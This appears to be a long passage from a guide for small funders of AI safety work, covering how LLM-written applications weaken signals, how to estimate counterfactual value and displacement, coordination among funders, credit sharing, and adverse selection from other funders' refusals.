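The clearest evidence of such a change comes from hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a short proposal and a price. Before LLMs spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped a worker as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring was a useful signal because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once LLMs were common, tailoring no longer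 predicted completion. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market without this signal, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied how employers on the same platform responded after April 2023, when some members got a tool that wrote cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, so people who did their own writing lost credit too. Employers relied more on reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. That may favour established workers over newcomers, and it isn't obviously a better way to choose, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

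Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the first five months, so the early damage may have been smaller than the simulation implies. They also found that most workers sent the tool's drafts with little or no editing, but when a worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher. That difference is about two-thirds of the average offer rate for letters written with the tool.

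Grant reviewers may be slower than employers to discount polish. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used word patterns to estimate how much of each abstract an LLM had written or altered, in both public awards and confidential proposals from two large American universities. The sample was 5,700 proposals and 131,000 awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). At the NIH, a proposal with high LLM involvement was about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than one with low involvement, even when both came from the same scientist. The study detected no difference at the National Science Foundation (NSF).

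NIH projects with more LLM involvement also produced about 5% more papers, but no detectable increase in highly cited ones. At both agencies, proposals with more LLM involvement were closer to work the agency had recently funded. Wording alone probably doesn't explain this, because abstracts from 2021 stayed about as distinctive when the researchers had an LLM rewrite them. These are correlations, and scientists might use LLMs more for routine projects than for strange ones. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian guesses that reviewers like safe projects that will yield several papers, and that LLMs help proposals fit that pattern. If so, a small funder looking for unusual work should be wary of feeling reassured by a polished proposal.

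### More applications, and funders closing their doors

LLMs have probably also increased the number of applications. The Research on Research Institute, which studies how funders work, found that applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025 (Times Higher Education, *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, 2026). The increases ranged from 14% for a British Academy fellowship to 142% for a European Union one. The institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* acknowledges that some of the increases may have other explanations. The NIH (2026) now limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, partly because of AI.

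The Robertson Trust, a Scottish charitable funder, closed its Large Grants to new applicants in May 2026, though existing grantees could still apply. The trust's *Our Funds Update* (2026) explained that demand had outgrown its budget and staff, and that it expected AI to be part of the reason. The trust was receiving more generic applications that fitted its priorities poorly, and the success rate across all its funds had fallen to 48%. In the previous financial year, 37% of first-time applicants for Large Grants had succeeded, compared with 71% of all applicants. The trust published no measure of how many applicants used AI, so its explanation is plausible but untested. *Relaunching our Large Grants* (2026) set the reopening for 14 September, with a short first stage so that staff could give applicants early guidance.

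Another British funder, the GC Gibson Charitable Trust, has gone further. It gives away a little over £500,000 a year, and it ended online applications after receiving more than 600 the year before. It now finds grantees through its trustees' networks and its list of past applicants, according to Civil Society's *Funder closes online applications and says AI has ‘ruined the process’* (2026). Like the employers on Freelancer.com, it now relies on reputation instead of written applications, which it no longer trusts. AI could help an outsider like B write a clearer proposal, but that won't help B if funders stop reading proposals from strangers.

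### When to discard an application quickly

There is a good argument for rejecting weak applications without much thought. Constantin finds that low-effort applications become more common as a grant programme becomes better known, and that an evaluator who wants to stay open to strangers has to be ruthless about them. She bins incomplete applications and uses Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Quick rejection also saves time. At three hours each, testing all 54 poor proposals in the illustration would take 162 hours, more than three times what Lightcone Commons suggests a funder set aside for a whole round.

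Calling applicants who send careless forms also encourages more people to send them, and the calls take time the funder could have spent on applicants who made an effort.

It is less clear that AI use is a good reason to discard an application. Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions to its current call for founders that its systems flag as AI-generated. Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, says in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026) that AI detection produces a huge number of false positives. He would rather funders judge what AI can't simulate, such as a record of good ideas, though that again puts newcomers at a disadvantage. In *AI and the future of funding applications*, the British charity research institute IVAR advises funders not to penalise AI use before they understand how and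 why the applicant used it.

Even a perfect AI-text detector would show only who wrote the sentences, so an applicant who used a chatbot to translate their own plan would fail along with one who asked it to invent a plan. AIM, which trains people to found charities, tries to separate the two in its application form by allowing AI help but rejecting answers that seem entirely AI-written, though staff still have to judge which answers those are.

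A small funder can mostly avoid the problem by rejecting applications for missing substance rather than poor presentation. It can reject an application that is out of scope, leaves required questions blank, or never says what anyone would do. If an application makes a specific and interesting claim, the funder can ask one question about it and reject the application if no useful answer comes back. That takes ten minutes and would keep B under consideration.

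### Separating the plan from the person

Kim, who is developing a course for grantmakers, argues that an ordinary application requires one person to work out what a field needs, design a project to meet that need, and show that they can run it. People who are good at working out what a field needs often have important jobs they don't want to leave, while those who could run a project well may have no original idea. Kim proposes that funders hire strategists, publish detailed plans, and then look for people to carry them out. Funders would then only have to judge whether a given person can execute a given plan.

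Parts of this already exist. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, invites pitches of 200 to 400 words for projects that would prepare the world for advanced AI. It develops the best into full plans and helps find someone to lead them. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* offers $10,000 to each published proposal's authors and $1,000 for an idea it later publishes. Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving lists initiatives it wants founders to start, and pays for successful referrals.

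Ambitious Impact (AIM) has done this the longest. For its September 2026 programme, it accepted only people who had no idea of their own for a global health charity, and offered them ideas that its researchers had picked. According to Giving What We Can's *AIM*, the programme has helped launch more than 50 charities, which had raised over $68 million by 2025. That is encouraging, but the amount raised doesn't show how much good the charities did, and Giving What We Can knew of no direct evaluation of the programme.

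The approach has advantages for someone like B. B would need only a few clear paragraphs to describe a good idea, and someone else could turn it into a plan. Or B could apply to run a project that a funder already understands, which would make the diagnosis unnecessary.

The weak point in Kim's argument is the claim that judging the person alone is much easier. According to Linch, when the LTFF's managers turned down projects they had seriously considered, the main reason was usually the person. Funders still have to assess the person when the plan is already published, and they have less evidence to go on, because applicants show judgement partly by choosing a good problem and a sensible approach. Applicants will need that judgement when the plan stops working. Publishing plans also doesn't guarantee that there will be people to carry them out. AIM had four animal welfare charities ready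 to launch and the capacity to start all of them, but expected to struggle to find founders. IFP says it is especially excited by proposals from people who intend to lead the work themselves.

Lists of plans also leave out ideas that nobody has yet explained well enough to convince the people who write the lists. EA Funds argues that starting from a funder's view works well for ideas someone already knows about, while open applications find "projects nobody thought to ask for". If B has a good idea, it may well be one of those projects.

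Small funders can't afford to employ strategists, so published lists of plans are mainly useful to them as somewhere to send capable applicants with weak ideas. If an applicant has a good idea but can't explain it, the funder could pay someone who knows the field to spend a few days writing it up with them. IFP pays $10,000 for a finished proposal, which is a rough upper limit on what this help should cost.

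## Estimating what would happen without the grant

After passing the short test, A is worth 3.1 units per dollar and B 2.0. Both figures assume that the project would not happen at all without the grant. That is probably wrong for A, because a team with a good record and a clear proposal can send it to other funders.

### What could happen instead

Another funder might pay for the project. The funder can ask applicants where else they have applied, for how much, when they expect an answer, and what they would do with the extra money if everyone said yes. Applicants have a reason to play down their other prospects, so the funder should also ask the other funders, with the applicant's permission, whether they would cover the whole project if nobody else did. On a shared platform such as Lightcone Commons, that may take only a message. If nobody will say, the funder can start from how often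 similar applicants find money within a year of a refusal.

Without the grant, the project might still go ahead later or on a smaller scale. The funder can ask what the applicant would do with half the money, and what they would lose if the grant arrived six months late. A convincing answer includes a specific deadline, such as a public consultation that closes in March or a colleague's contract that ends in June.

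The applicant might do the work unpaid. Applicants have a reason to say no if asked outright whether they would carry on without money, so it is better to ask what they did on the project in the last three months and how long their savings will last. Refusing everyone who would carry on anyway penalises commitment, and people usually get less done in their evenings than in a working week. When estimating what the grant would add, the funder should subtract only the work that would get done without it.

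Without the grant, the applicant might do something else of value. A useful question is "What will you be doing in the spring if we say no?" If the answer is a job at another safety organisation, the grant moves a useful person from one post to another. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2026) counts a project's value as what remains after subtracting what the people and the money would otherwise have achieved.

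### Value per dollar

Whether another funder would pay for the project usually matters most, and it is the easiest factor to put into a formula. Let *v* be the project's value per dollar, *p* the chance that another funder would pay, and *b* the value per dollar of what that funder would otherwise do with the money.

With probability 1 − *p*, nobody else would pay. The project then happens only because of the grant, and each dollar adds *v*. With probability *p*, the project would happen anyway, and the grant only leaves the other funder with money to spend on something else. This is *displacement*, which people in the field often call "funging", and each dollar then adds *b*. Putting the two cases together gives

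value per dollar = (1 − *p*)*v* + *pb*.

The funder should compare the result with the funding bar of one unit. Suppose A has an 80% chance of finding the money elsewhere and B has a 10% chance. If the money that a grant to A frees up for the other funder does half as much good as the bar, A is worth 0.2 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.02 units.

| Value of the released money (*b*) | A (*v* = 3.1, *p* = 0.8) | B (*v* = 2, *p* = 0.1) |
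|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.90 |

B is the better grant in every row, although A is the better project. If the other funder would leave the released money idle, A doesn't reach the bar.

A funder can rarely estimate *p* to within ten percentage points, but it often doesn't need to. In the middle row, A would rank above B only if A's chance of finding other money were below about 48%. So the funder mostly has to judge whether A is more likely than not to find another backer.

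When the released money does exactly as much good as the bar, the formula becomes simpler. Setting *b* to 1 and subtracting the bar leaves

gain over the bar = (1 − *p*)(*v* − 1).

A high *p* shrinks this gain but can't make it negative if *v* is above 1. A's gain over the bar falls from 2.1 units per dollar to 0.42, and would still be 0.02 at *p* = 0.99. At worst, the two funders swap projects, and nothing is lost if both would have spent the money equally well.

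If *b* is below the bar, a project above the bar can be a bad grant. The break-even point is

*p* = (*v* − 1) / (*v* − *b*).

A stops being worth funding once *p* passes 81% if *b* is 0.5, or 68% if *b* is 0. The released money could also do more good than the funder's own alternative, for instance if the other funder knows the field better. If *b* were 2, A would be worth 2.22 units per dollar, more than B, and most of that value would come from the other funder's next grant.

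The same formula covers the other outcomes with small changes. If nobody else pays but the applicant would still achieve something worth *u* per dollar requested, the funder should replace *v* with *v* − *u*. For example, if B would work on the project in the evenings and achieve a quarter of the result, *u* is 0.5. Funding B is then worth 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.40, which is lower than before but still well above the bar.

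A delay increases the difference a grant makes. Suppose another funder would pay for A, but so late that the project would lose a fifth of its value. Paying now saves that fifth and frees the other funder's money, which raises A from 1.02 to 1.52. Small funders can often decide faster than institutions, so preventing a delay may be their best reason to fund a project that others would eventually support.

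### What happened to applicants who just missed out

Economists have measured what grants add by comparing applicants just above a funding cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly the same apart from the money, so the rejected applicants' results are a reasonable guide to how the funded ones would have done without a grant.

*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examines all applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase. That implies about 15 papers with the grant and 14 without it, so a funder that took credit for all 15 would overstate its effect about fifteenfold. The result fits a competitive market for research money, in which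 scientists who are denied an NIH grant turn to another source.

The NIH's money may still have been useful. If a rejected scientist gets money from another funder, somebody else goes without it. When the NIH pays instead, the other funder can support that second person, whose papers don't show up in a comparison of funded and rejected NIH applicants. In the formula's terms, Jacob and Lefgren measured something close to (1 − *p*)*v* and left out *pb*.

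Small energy firms seem to have had fewer alternatives. The US Department of Energy gives them grants through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, where officials rank the applicants in each competition before they know how many will win. Using those rankings, Howell (2017) found in *Financing Innovation* that an early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. In her 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, that chance rose from 10% to 19%. The effects were stronger for firms that had trouble raising money.

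Her later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (2019), covered more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. An award of up to $150,000 left a firm with about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than it would otherwise have had. Young and small firms gained the most. The effect on patents, weighted by how often others cited them, shrank by 20% for each SBIR award a firm had already won.

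The size of the patent effect is uncertain. The 2019 report put it at about 250%, while the National Academies describe the 2017 article as finding an increase of at least 30%. Both found an increase, but a funder shouldn't rely on either number.

The larger follow-up grants did much less per dollar. Winners of an early award could apply for up to $1 million more, and Howell found no statistically significant effect of this second grant on jobs, pay or revenue. Too few firms competed for it to allow the same careful comparison, but she notes that the cruder method she used instead would tend to exaggerate the benefits.

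In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her work for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Howell writes that the early energy grants did not replace private investment on average, though they seemed to among larger firms that won many awards. She warns that a programme that subsidises only the "best projects" may pay for work that private investors would have funded anyway.

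Her summary also compares two kinds of competition run by the US Air Force. In some, the Air Force precisely specified the technology it wanted, and winning had no measurable effect on whether a firm patented, raised venture capital or sold to the military. In open competitions, where firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need, winning made all three more likely. This was partly because open competitions attracted newer firms with fewer earlier defence contracts. But open awards also had larger effects among firms that entered both kinds, so the freedom to choose the project seems to have mattered too.

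Tax credits for start-up investors are an example of almost pure displacement. The credits increased the number of these investments by about 18%, according to the NBER summary, but Howell and her colleagues found no sign that they created more high-tech firms or jobs. Some of the subsidised deals would have happened anyway, often with money from insiders or the founder's family.

Even when another funder steps in, the work may change. Howell and other colleagues found that American university researchers whose federal funding fell published less and were only about half as likely to found a high-tech company, but were twice as likely to appear as inventors on a patent. This was partly because they shifted to private funders, which have a commercial reason to control the results. A safety researcher who loses a grant and takes money from an AI company may likewise produce something different,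 so the funder should ask both whether other money is available and what it would pay for.

A grant can also help its recipient attract other money later. Bol and colleagues compared young Dutch scientists just above and just below a funding threshold and found that the winners went on to receive more funding, according to The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*. An early grant is therefore worth more to the applicant than its amount suggests. The world gains less, because some of the later money would otherwise have gone to equally good people who missed out the first time.

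Results from other programmes differ a lot. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect of Russian grants in medicine on how much the winners published or how often others cited them. Its review of earlier work found that the largest estimated effect was a gain of six articles among physicists, and that no randomised trial had settled the question.

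This evidence suggests that *p* is likely to be low for applicants who are young, new to the funder's field and unable to raise money elsewhere. It doesn't give a small funder a value of *p* for a project on catastrophic risk.

### Why easily noticed projects have more options

A's record and clear proposal raise a funder's estimate of *v*, but other funders can see them too, so they also raise *p*. This is why EA Funds warns that donors choosing alone tend to back the projects that need money least.

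In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, Linch wrote that professional grantmakers' evaluations also have less direct counterfactual impact than one might guess, because if one grantmaker turns down the best applications, another will probably fund them. But approving a strong application promptly still saves the applicant and the next grantmaker time, and Linch thought this made up for most of the shortfall.

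But visible projects don't always have other willing funders. Stein-Perlman thinks that funders have already taken the best opportunities in some areas, while in others excellent projects go unfunded because nobody is paying attention. A polished proposal in a neglected field may have a lower *p* than a confused one in a popular field. The funder should therefore find out who else funds this kind of work before guessing *p* from how well a proposal is presented.

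### The dispute over small donations

Benjamin Todd (2021), in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, argued that a small donor's money does about as much good per dollar as a large foundation's, even if big foundations can fund most of what they want. His example was the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley that had recently received $11 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). If someone gives the centre $1,000, either the centre has $1,000 more to spend, or Open Philanthropy gives it $1,000 less next time and spends the money on the next grant on its own list. Either way, the donation does roughly as much good as the foundation's last $1,000.

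In the formula, this means that *b* is about as high as the funding bar. Critics doubted that. One critic, replying to Todd, proposed a more pessimistic starting point, which was to ask why a project was a good idea if the biggest foundation hadn't funded it, and why it needed more money if the foundation had.

How much good the released money does depends on how the foundation decides what to fund. If it spends a fixed sum each year, a small gift lets it fund one more project on its list. If it already funds everything above a fixed standard, or everything it has time to examine, the money may go unspent for years.

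A commenter on Todd's article thought both of his cases were too optimistic. A research group that has already hired everyone it thinks worth hiring can't do much with an extra 1%, because the next candidate may be far less useful. Open Philanthropy was giving away less than 2% of its endowment a year, which suggested to the commenter that it couldn't find other projects nearly as good as those it had chosen.

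Todd replied that returns fall gradually. Even if one organisation runs out of good uses for money, he argued, the field as a whole won't, and a foundation that intends to give everything away will lower its standards slightly as more money comes in. The commenter accepted this for global health, where money can buy more of the same thing, but not for research, where most of the cost is salaries.

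Both sides have a point, and the answer probably varies by foundation and year. Todd was also writing when the FTX Foundation, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, looked like a second large source of money. FTX collapsed in 2022, and some groups that had counted on the foundation's grants lost them.

A small funder doesn't have to settle the argument. The answer determines whether A is a good grant, since A's value rises from 0.62 to 1.42 as *b* goes from 0 to 1, but B's value rises only from 1.80 to 1.90 because another funder is unlikely to support it. A funder who is unsure what large foundations do with released money therefore has an extra reason to prefer projects those foundations are unlikely to support.

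Todd and his critics largely agreed on this. He suggested that small donors could sometimes do better than foundations by supporting people they know personally, making grants too small for a foundation to examine, or giving to campaigns that can't take more than a few thousand dollars from any one person. He encouraged people who give $100,000 to $2 million a year to choose an area and spend one or two days a month researching it.

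### How AI wealth changes the estimate

New money could quickly make these estimates outdated. The Associated Press reported in 2026 that the AI company Anthropic had gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares, though many employees can't sell or give away most of their holdings until next spring.

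In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) estimated in May how much wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic would add to charitable giving. She counted about $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, $90 billion from Anthropic's founders and $60 billion from its employees. Giving away 10% of that $370 billion each year would come to $37 billion. If the companies doubled in value and donors gave 15%, the annual figure would be around $100 billion. All American charitable giving comes to about $600 billion a year.

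Donors might intend to spend these sums, but actual spending could be much lower. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), one participant pointed out that wealthy people gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year after earlier surges of wealth. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year. The same participant thought Ransohoff's estimate could also turn out far too low. In Fortune (2026), two advisers to technology donors described follow-through as underwhelming after more than a decade of the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to donate most of their fortunes.

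Even the lower figure could matter a great deal to such a small field, though most of the money may go elsewhere. More funders looking for projects would raise *p*. Released money would probably also do less good, because each funder would already have funded the best projects on its list. If, for illustration, A's chance of finding other money rose to 90%, B's rose to 30%, and *b* fell to 0.3, A would be worth 0.58 units per dollar and B 1.49.

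But the funder needs to estimate B's chance of finding other money in time. If B needs an answer this winter, money from shares that nobody can sell until spring will come too late. The grant might then let the project start a year earlier than it would have if someone else had eventually funded it, and the funder has to judge how much that year is worth.

This is also an argument for giving early. In late 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics at SecureBio, argued that a donor's dollars are worth more now if a lot of money is about to reach the charities they care about. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that he said he would probably plan his giving on that basis. Some large funders seem to agree. The story carried by WFTV reported that Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends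 global health charities, to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected much more money from others.

An early grant may also help create something for later donors to fund. Ransohoff believes the field has far too few good organisations to absorb the money. A group that starts now with $50,000 could have a year's results to show when larger donors arrive, but this helps only if the first grant produces something worth expanding.

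Stein-Perlman argues that a poorly informed donor who expects to learn more should generally hold on to the money. Almost all the well-informed donors among Stein-Perlman's friends reportedly regret their earlier gifts. Kaufman's argument is strongest for a funder who already knows of a good project.

The new money may also not reach some groups at all. Transformer suspected that organisations such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, would receive little from the sale of Anthropic shares. For an applicant like that, *p* may stay low however much money enters the field. A small funder should ask whether the likely new donors would want to support the project, and whether they could do so publicly.

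### Paying only when nobody else will

Stein-Perlman thinks funders need to understand displacement, but calls it generally uncooperative and bad to let everyone else decide first and fund only what they leave. A funder who looks only at the formula might adopt this rule because it is the simplest way to deal with *p*.

It is easy to see why if two funders both follow it. Suppose they both like a $50,000 project that would produce 150,000 units. Each funder expects its own next-best use of $50,000 to produce 50,000 units, but thinks the other's next-best use would produce only half as much. (All these numbers are invented.)

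| Who pays | Total value as the first funder sees it | Total value as the second funder sees it |
|---|---|---|
| The first funder | 175,000 | 200,000 |
| The second funder | 200,000 | 175,000 |
| Each pays half | 187,500 | 187,500 |
| Nobody | 75,000 | 75,000 |

Each funder would rather the other paid, because it prefers its own next project, but would much rather pay than see the project fail. Waiting can gain a funder at most 25,000 units, whereas losing the project would leave it 100,000 units worse off than paying for it. Even if the other funder is certain to pay eventually, waiting is a mistake when the chance that the applicant will give up first is more than 20%.

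The funders are in conflict only because each values the other's projects less than its own. If both thought that either funder would spend the money freed up equally well, neither would care who paid. Funders who trust each other's judgement therefore have less reason to try to make the other pay.

Waiting to see whether others will fund a project also makes people less honest. A funder who plans to pay does better by keeping quiet, since other funders will hold back if they know. Applicants learn to hide other offers, or to ask for help only a week before their money runs out. Stein-Perlman advises funders not to give people a reason to withhold opportunities until they are urgent, even if this loses a little value.

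Funders don't need to negotiate when a project clearly falls within one funder's remit. A foundation with a biosecurity programme should normally fund a large biosecurity group that it knows well, while a small funder may be the natural first supporter of someone in its own city or field. When both are equally suited, they can split the cost, as Lightcone Commons lets its funders do.

A small funder can also promise to cover a gap if nobody else does by a certain date. Stein-Perlman describes committing quickly so that a project can start, and then often finding another donor to provide the money. The applicant gets most of the benefit of a grant straight away. Everyone also knows what will happen if they do nothing, which they wouldn't if the funder waited in secret.

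Matching is another option. Stein-Perlman considers public matching pledges usually deceptive, presumably because the large donor would often have given the money anyway, but thinks they can be a fair way for funders to share costs. A genuine match draws in a foundation's money instead of displacing it. If the foundation adds a dollar for each dollar a small funder gives, the project gets two dollars and the foundation's next choice loses one. Each dollar from the small funder is then worth 2*v* − *b*. With *v* at 2 and *b* at 1, that is 3 units, as long as the project can use the second dollar as well as the first.

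### Sharing the credit

Counterfactual impact is an awkward way to divide credit among several people. Stein-Perlman gives the example of a grantmaker who finds a project that turns $1 million into 10 million units, when the money would otherwise have produced 1 million. Counterfactually, the grantmaker is responsible for the gain of 9 million, because it wouldn't have happened without them. The same is true of the people who carry out the project, so the individual credits add up to more than the total gain.

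Funders' separate estimates of the difference they made can also add up to less than their combined effect. If either of two funders would have paid for a project without the other, neither one changed whether it happened, even though the project needed one of them.

The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides credit so that the shares add up to the total. Each participant's share is the average amount they add when the participants join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

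Suppose for simplicity that A is certain to produce 3.1 units per dollar, a gain of 105,000 units over the bar, and that two funders are equally willing to pay for it. A funder adds the whole gain only when it arrives after the team and before the other funder, which happens in one of the six possible orders of arrival. Each funder therefore gets one-sixth of the credit, or 17,500 units. The team adds the whole gain in the other four orders, so it gets 70,000.

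For B, suppose only one funder is willing to pay. The gain over the bar is 50,000 units, and the project needs both the applicant and the funder, so each gets credit for 25,000. The funder gets more credit for B than for A, as it did on the counterfactual measure. But it still gets some credit for A, so funders have less reason to avoid projects that others might support.

These shares can mislead a funder who uses them to choose grants. Suppose a third project has a gain over the bar of only 10,000 units and nobody else will fund it. Supporting it would earn the funder 5,000 units of credit, compared with 17,500 for A. But if the other funder is sure to pay for A and would spend any money freed up on projects at the bar, supporting A adds nothing, while supporting the third project adds 10,000 units.

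Shapley values also require a list of everyone who could have taken part and an estimate of what every combination of them would have achieved, and small funders seldom have this information. The values are more useful for agreeing how to divide a bill or describing a joint success fairly. A funder deciding where to send $50,000 still has to estimate what would happen without it. Sharing that estimate with other funders can reduce the harm caused when funders wait for each other to pay.

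## Learning from other funders' refusals

B looks like the better grant because nobody else is likely to pay for it. That is encouraging if no other funder has looked at B, but if several have looked and said no, they may have had good reasons. The projects for which a small funder's money matters most are often ones that another funder has already turned down, in some cases rightly.

### The winner's curse

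Suppose five people bid for a jar that holds $100 in coins. They can't count the coins, so they guess $70, $85, $100, $115 and $130, and each bids their guess. The guesses are right on average, but the person who guessed $130 wins the jar and loses $30. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. The bidder with the most optimistic error wins, even if nobody is foolish, and that error tends to grow with the number of bidders. A sensible bidder asks what the jar is probably worth if everybody else guessed lower, and bids less.

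A funder who pays for a project that others declined may, like the highest bidder in an auction, have overestimated its value. Zach Stein-Perlman points out in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* that a funder makes a difference only when nobody else wanted to pay. If the others might know something the funder doesn't, their refusals are evidence against the project.

*Adverse selection* is the tendency of projects still seeking money to be worse than they look, because better-informed funders have declined them. Similarly, a used car may be worse than it looks if the mechanic next door has already decided not to buy it. This differs from the winner's curse, which can occur even when all the funders are equally well informed and just make different mistakes.

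This affects A as well, because its value of 1.02 units per dollar assumed that A would be just as good a project if every other funder turned it down. Suppose instead that four other funders will each examine A independently, and that each refuses 50% of good projects and 90% of bad ones. (These numbers, like all the others for A and B, are illustrations.) The chance that all four refuse is 19%, close to the 20% assumed before. But if they do, A's chance of being good falls from 78% to 25%, and its worth falls from 3.1 units per dollar to 1.0. Since this is the case in which A needs the small funder's money, the value of a grant to A falls from 1.02 to 0.60. The 1.02 figure is right only if other funders would decline A for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as an empty budget.

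### What other funders knew

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes anonymised applications that a central funder, usually the LTFF, rejected. Other grantmakers or private donors later funded many of them.

| What an outsider could see | What the funder found out |
|---|---|
| An academic with a new approach to safety, in a field none of the managers knew | A respected scientist in a neighbouring field said the approach was common there |
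| Fashionable terms and a few endorsements | After careful reading, the managers couldn't tell the work from ordinary research on making AI more capable |
| A fresh look at AI safety from a rarely heard academic discipline | Someone in that general field said the applicant's published work lacked rigour |
| A smart applicant with a promising plan | An earlier grant had produced no results and no explanation |
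| A promising plan | An earlier grant had produced mediocre results |
| A project in a sensitive field | Another funder had serious doubts about the leader's professional competence |
| A promising application | Linch looked into rumours about the applicant and found problems of integrity or character |

Two of these discoveries took only a conversation with someone in roughly the right field, which a small funder could also arrange. But reading the application more carefully would not have revealed the disappointing grants or the doubts about competence.

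Some donors told one of the LTFF's managers that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could pay faster themselves. In several of these cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

Linch also included a counterexample. A few details in an applicant's history seemed slightly worrying, and while Linch was trying to investigate them, another funder paid for the project, apparently without making the same checks. Linch later became reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. If every funder had been as careful as Linch, the applicant might have received no funding.

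Small funders can learn little from these cases about how often refusals rest on hidden problems, because Linch chose them partly for involving possible harm or being interesting, altered some details and merged some cases. The managers usually rejected applications because they didn't expect enough benefit for the money. One commenter asked what share of refusals came from a bad applicant, a bad proposal, a poor fit or a lack of funds. Small funders would benefit a lot from knowing this, but they can't work it out from Linch's examples.

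### What a refusal does to B

B passed the test of its plan, so it has a 50% chance of being good. Suppose another funder, which refuses 50% of good projects and 90% of bad ones, examined B and refused it. The odds that B is good then fall from 1:1 to 50:90, which is a 36% chance. A second, independent refusal lowers the chance to 24%.

The last column below uses the formula for value per dollar, with a 10% chance that someone else would pay and a value of 0.5 for any money released.

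| What the funder learns about B | Chance of being good | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else has judged it | 50% | 1.85 |
| One refusal, for scope or lack of time | 50% | 1.85 |
| One refusal, with an even chance that it was informed | 44% | 1.64 |
| One informed refusal | 36% | 1.34 |
| Two informed refusals, one copied from the other | 36% | 1.34 |
| Two independent informed refusals | 24% | 0.90 |

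B is still worth funding after one informed refusal, but not after two independent ones. Each refusal also makes it less likely that anyone else will pay, which slightly raises the difference a grant would make. That increase isn't enough to justify funding B after two refusals, because B would then be worth only 0.94 even if nobody else would ever pay.

The result depends on how well the other funders tell good projects from bad. A programme that turns down nearly everyone, as ACX Grants does, must turn down many good projects, so its refusals are weaker evidence of low quality. If such a programme refused 90% of good projects and 98% of bad ones, its refusal would lower B's chance of being good only from 50% to 48%.

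A refusal can also be based on something the funder already knows. If another funder declined B because the proposal was confusing, the refusal provides no new information, since the funder has already marked B down for that. It would provide new information if the other funder had called B, asked about the plan and got poor answers.

It is hard to check whether funders refused a project independently. Two funders may have asked the same expert, or the second may have heard about the first one's decision. They may also share a blind spot. If everyone in a small field thinks a certain kind of research is hopeless, five refusals may be little more informative than one. Linch notes that closely coordinated grantmakers may make the same errors, while a network of independent funders is more likely to catch an unusual but excellent project.

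A commenter usefully suggested that newcomers should defer more to other funders when most of those funders do their own checking, and do more checking themselves when most funders follow each other.

### Finding out why

The funder should start by asking B which other funders declined, when, what version of the plan they saw, what reasons they gave, and whether the funder may contact them. An old refusal may concern a problem that B has since fixed. It also matters who refused. Linch thought a rejection by the US National Science Foundation was not very relevant to the LTFF, whereas one by Lightspeed, a funder in the same field, might be.

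B may not know why other funders refused. In most cases like those in the table, the LTFF did not give applicants such detailed explanations. Linch once wrote fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant but was talked out of sending it, and later thought that was probably the right decision. The funder therefore has to ask the other funders directly. A good question is "Did anyone examine this on its merits, and did you find anything I couldn't see from the application?"

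The answers will usually fall into one of four groups:

- *Nobody examined it.* The other funder was short of time or money, or the grant was below its minimum size. The funder can ignore the refusal.
- *It didn't fit.* The project was outside the other funder's scope or raised legal or reputational problems for it. The funder can ignore this too, unless it has the same constraint.
- *The other funder examined it and gave a weak reason.* It may have misunderstood the plan, or relied on a rumour that turns out to be false. The funder should check the point and give the refusal little weight if it doesn't hold up.
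- *The other funder examined it and gave a good reason, or a reason it can't disclose.* This is an informed refusal, and the funder should lower its estimate.

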